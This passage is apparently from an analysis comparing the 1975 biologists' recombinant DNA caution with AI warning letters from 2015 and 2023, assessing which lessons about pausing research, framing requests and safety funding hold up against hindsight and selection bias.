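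Hindsight also distorts the comparison. In 1975 the biologists did not know that genes often move between species in nature, so their caution is easier to criticize now than it was then. Grace therefore separates several questions that people tend to run together: whether the prediction was right, whether it was reasonable at the time, whether the precautions helped, and whether they would have helped had the danger been real. The biologists' prediction was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. Nobody yet knows whether the predictions about superintelligence are right, so it is too early to say whether the people who gave the AI warnings will look like Berg or like Drexler.

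Lessons about what is possible hold up best against these objections, because one good example is enough to show that something can happen. Scientists who control a small field can voluntarily stop some of their work for a few months, even when many of them disagree. The lesson that it matters what people ask for also holds up fairly well, because the AI letters support it without the 1970s example. Researchers and donors readily supported a request for research in 2015, while companies ignored a request to pause in 2023. However, AI changed a great deal between the two letters, which weakens the comparison.

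The link between distrust and exclusion is weaker because the evidence for it comes largely from one city. The three episodes barely support the lessons about where safety money usually goes and how often researchers' fears of a backlash come true. Testing those lessons would require a list of warnings chosen without regard to fame, including those that led to nothing.
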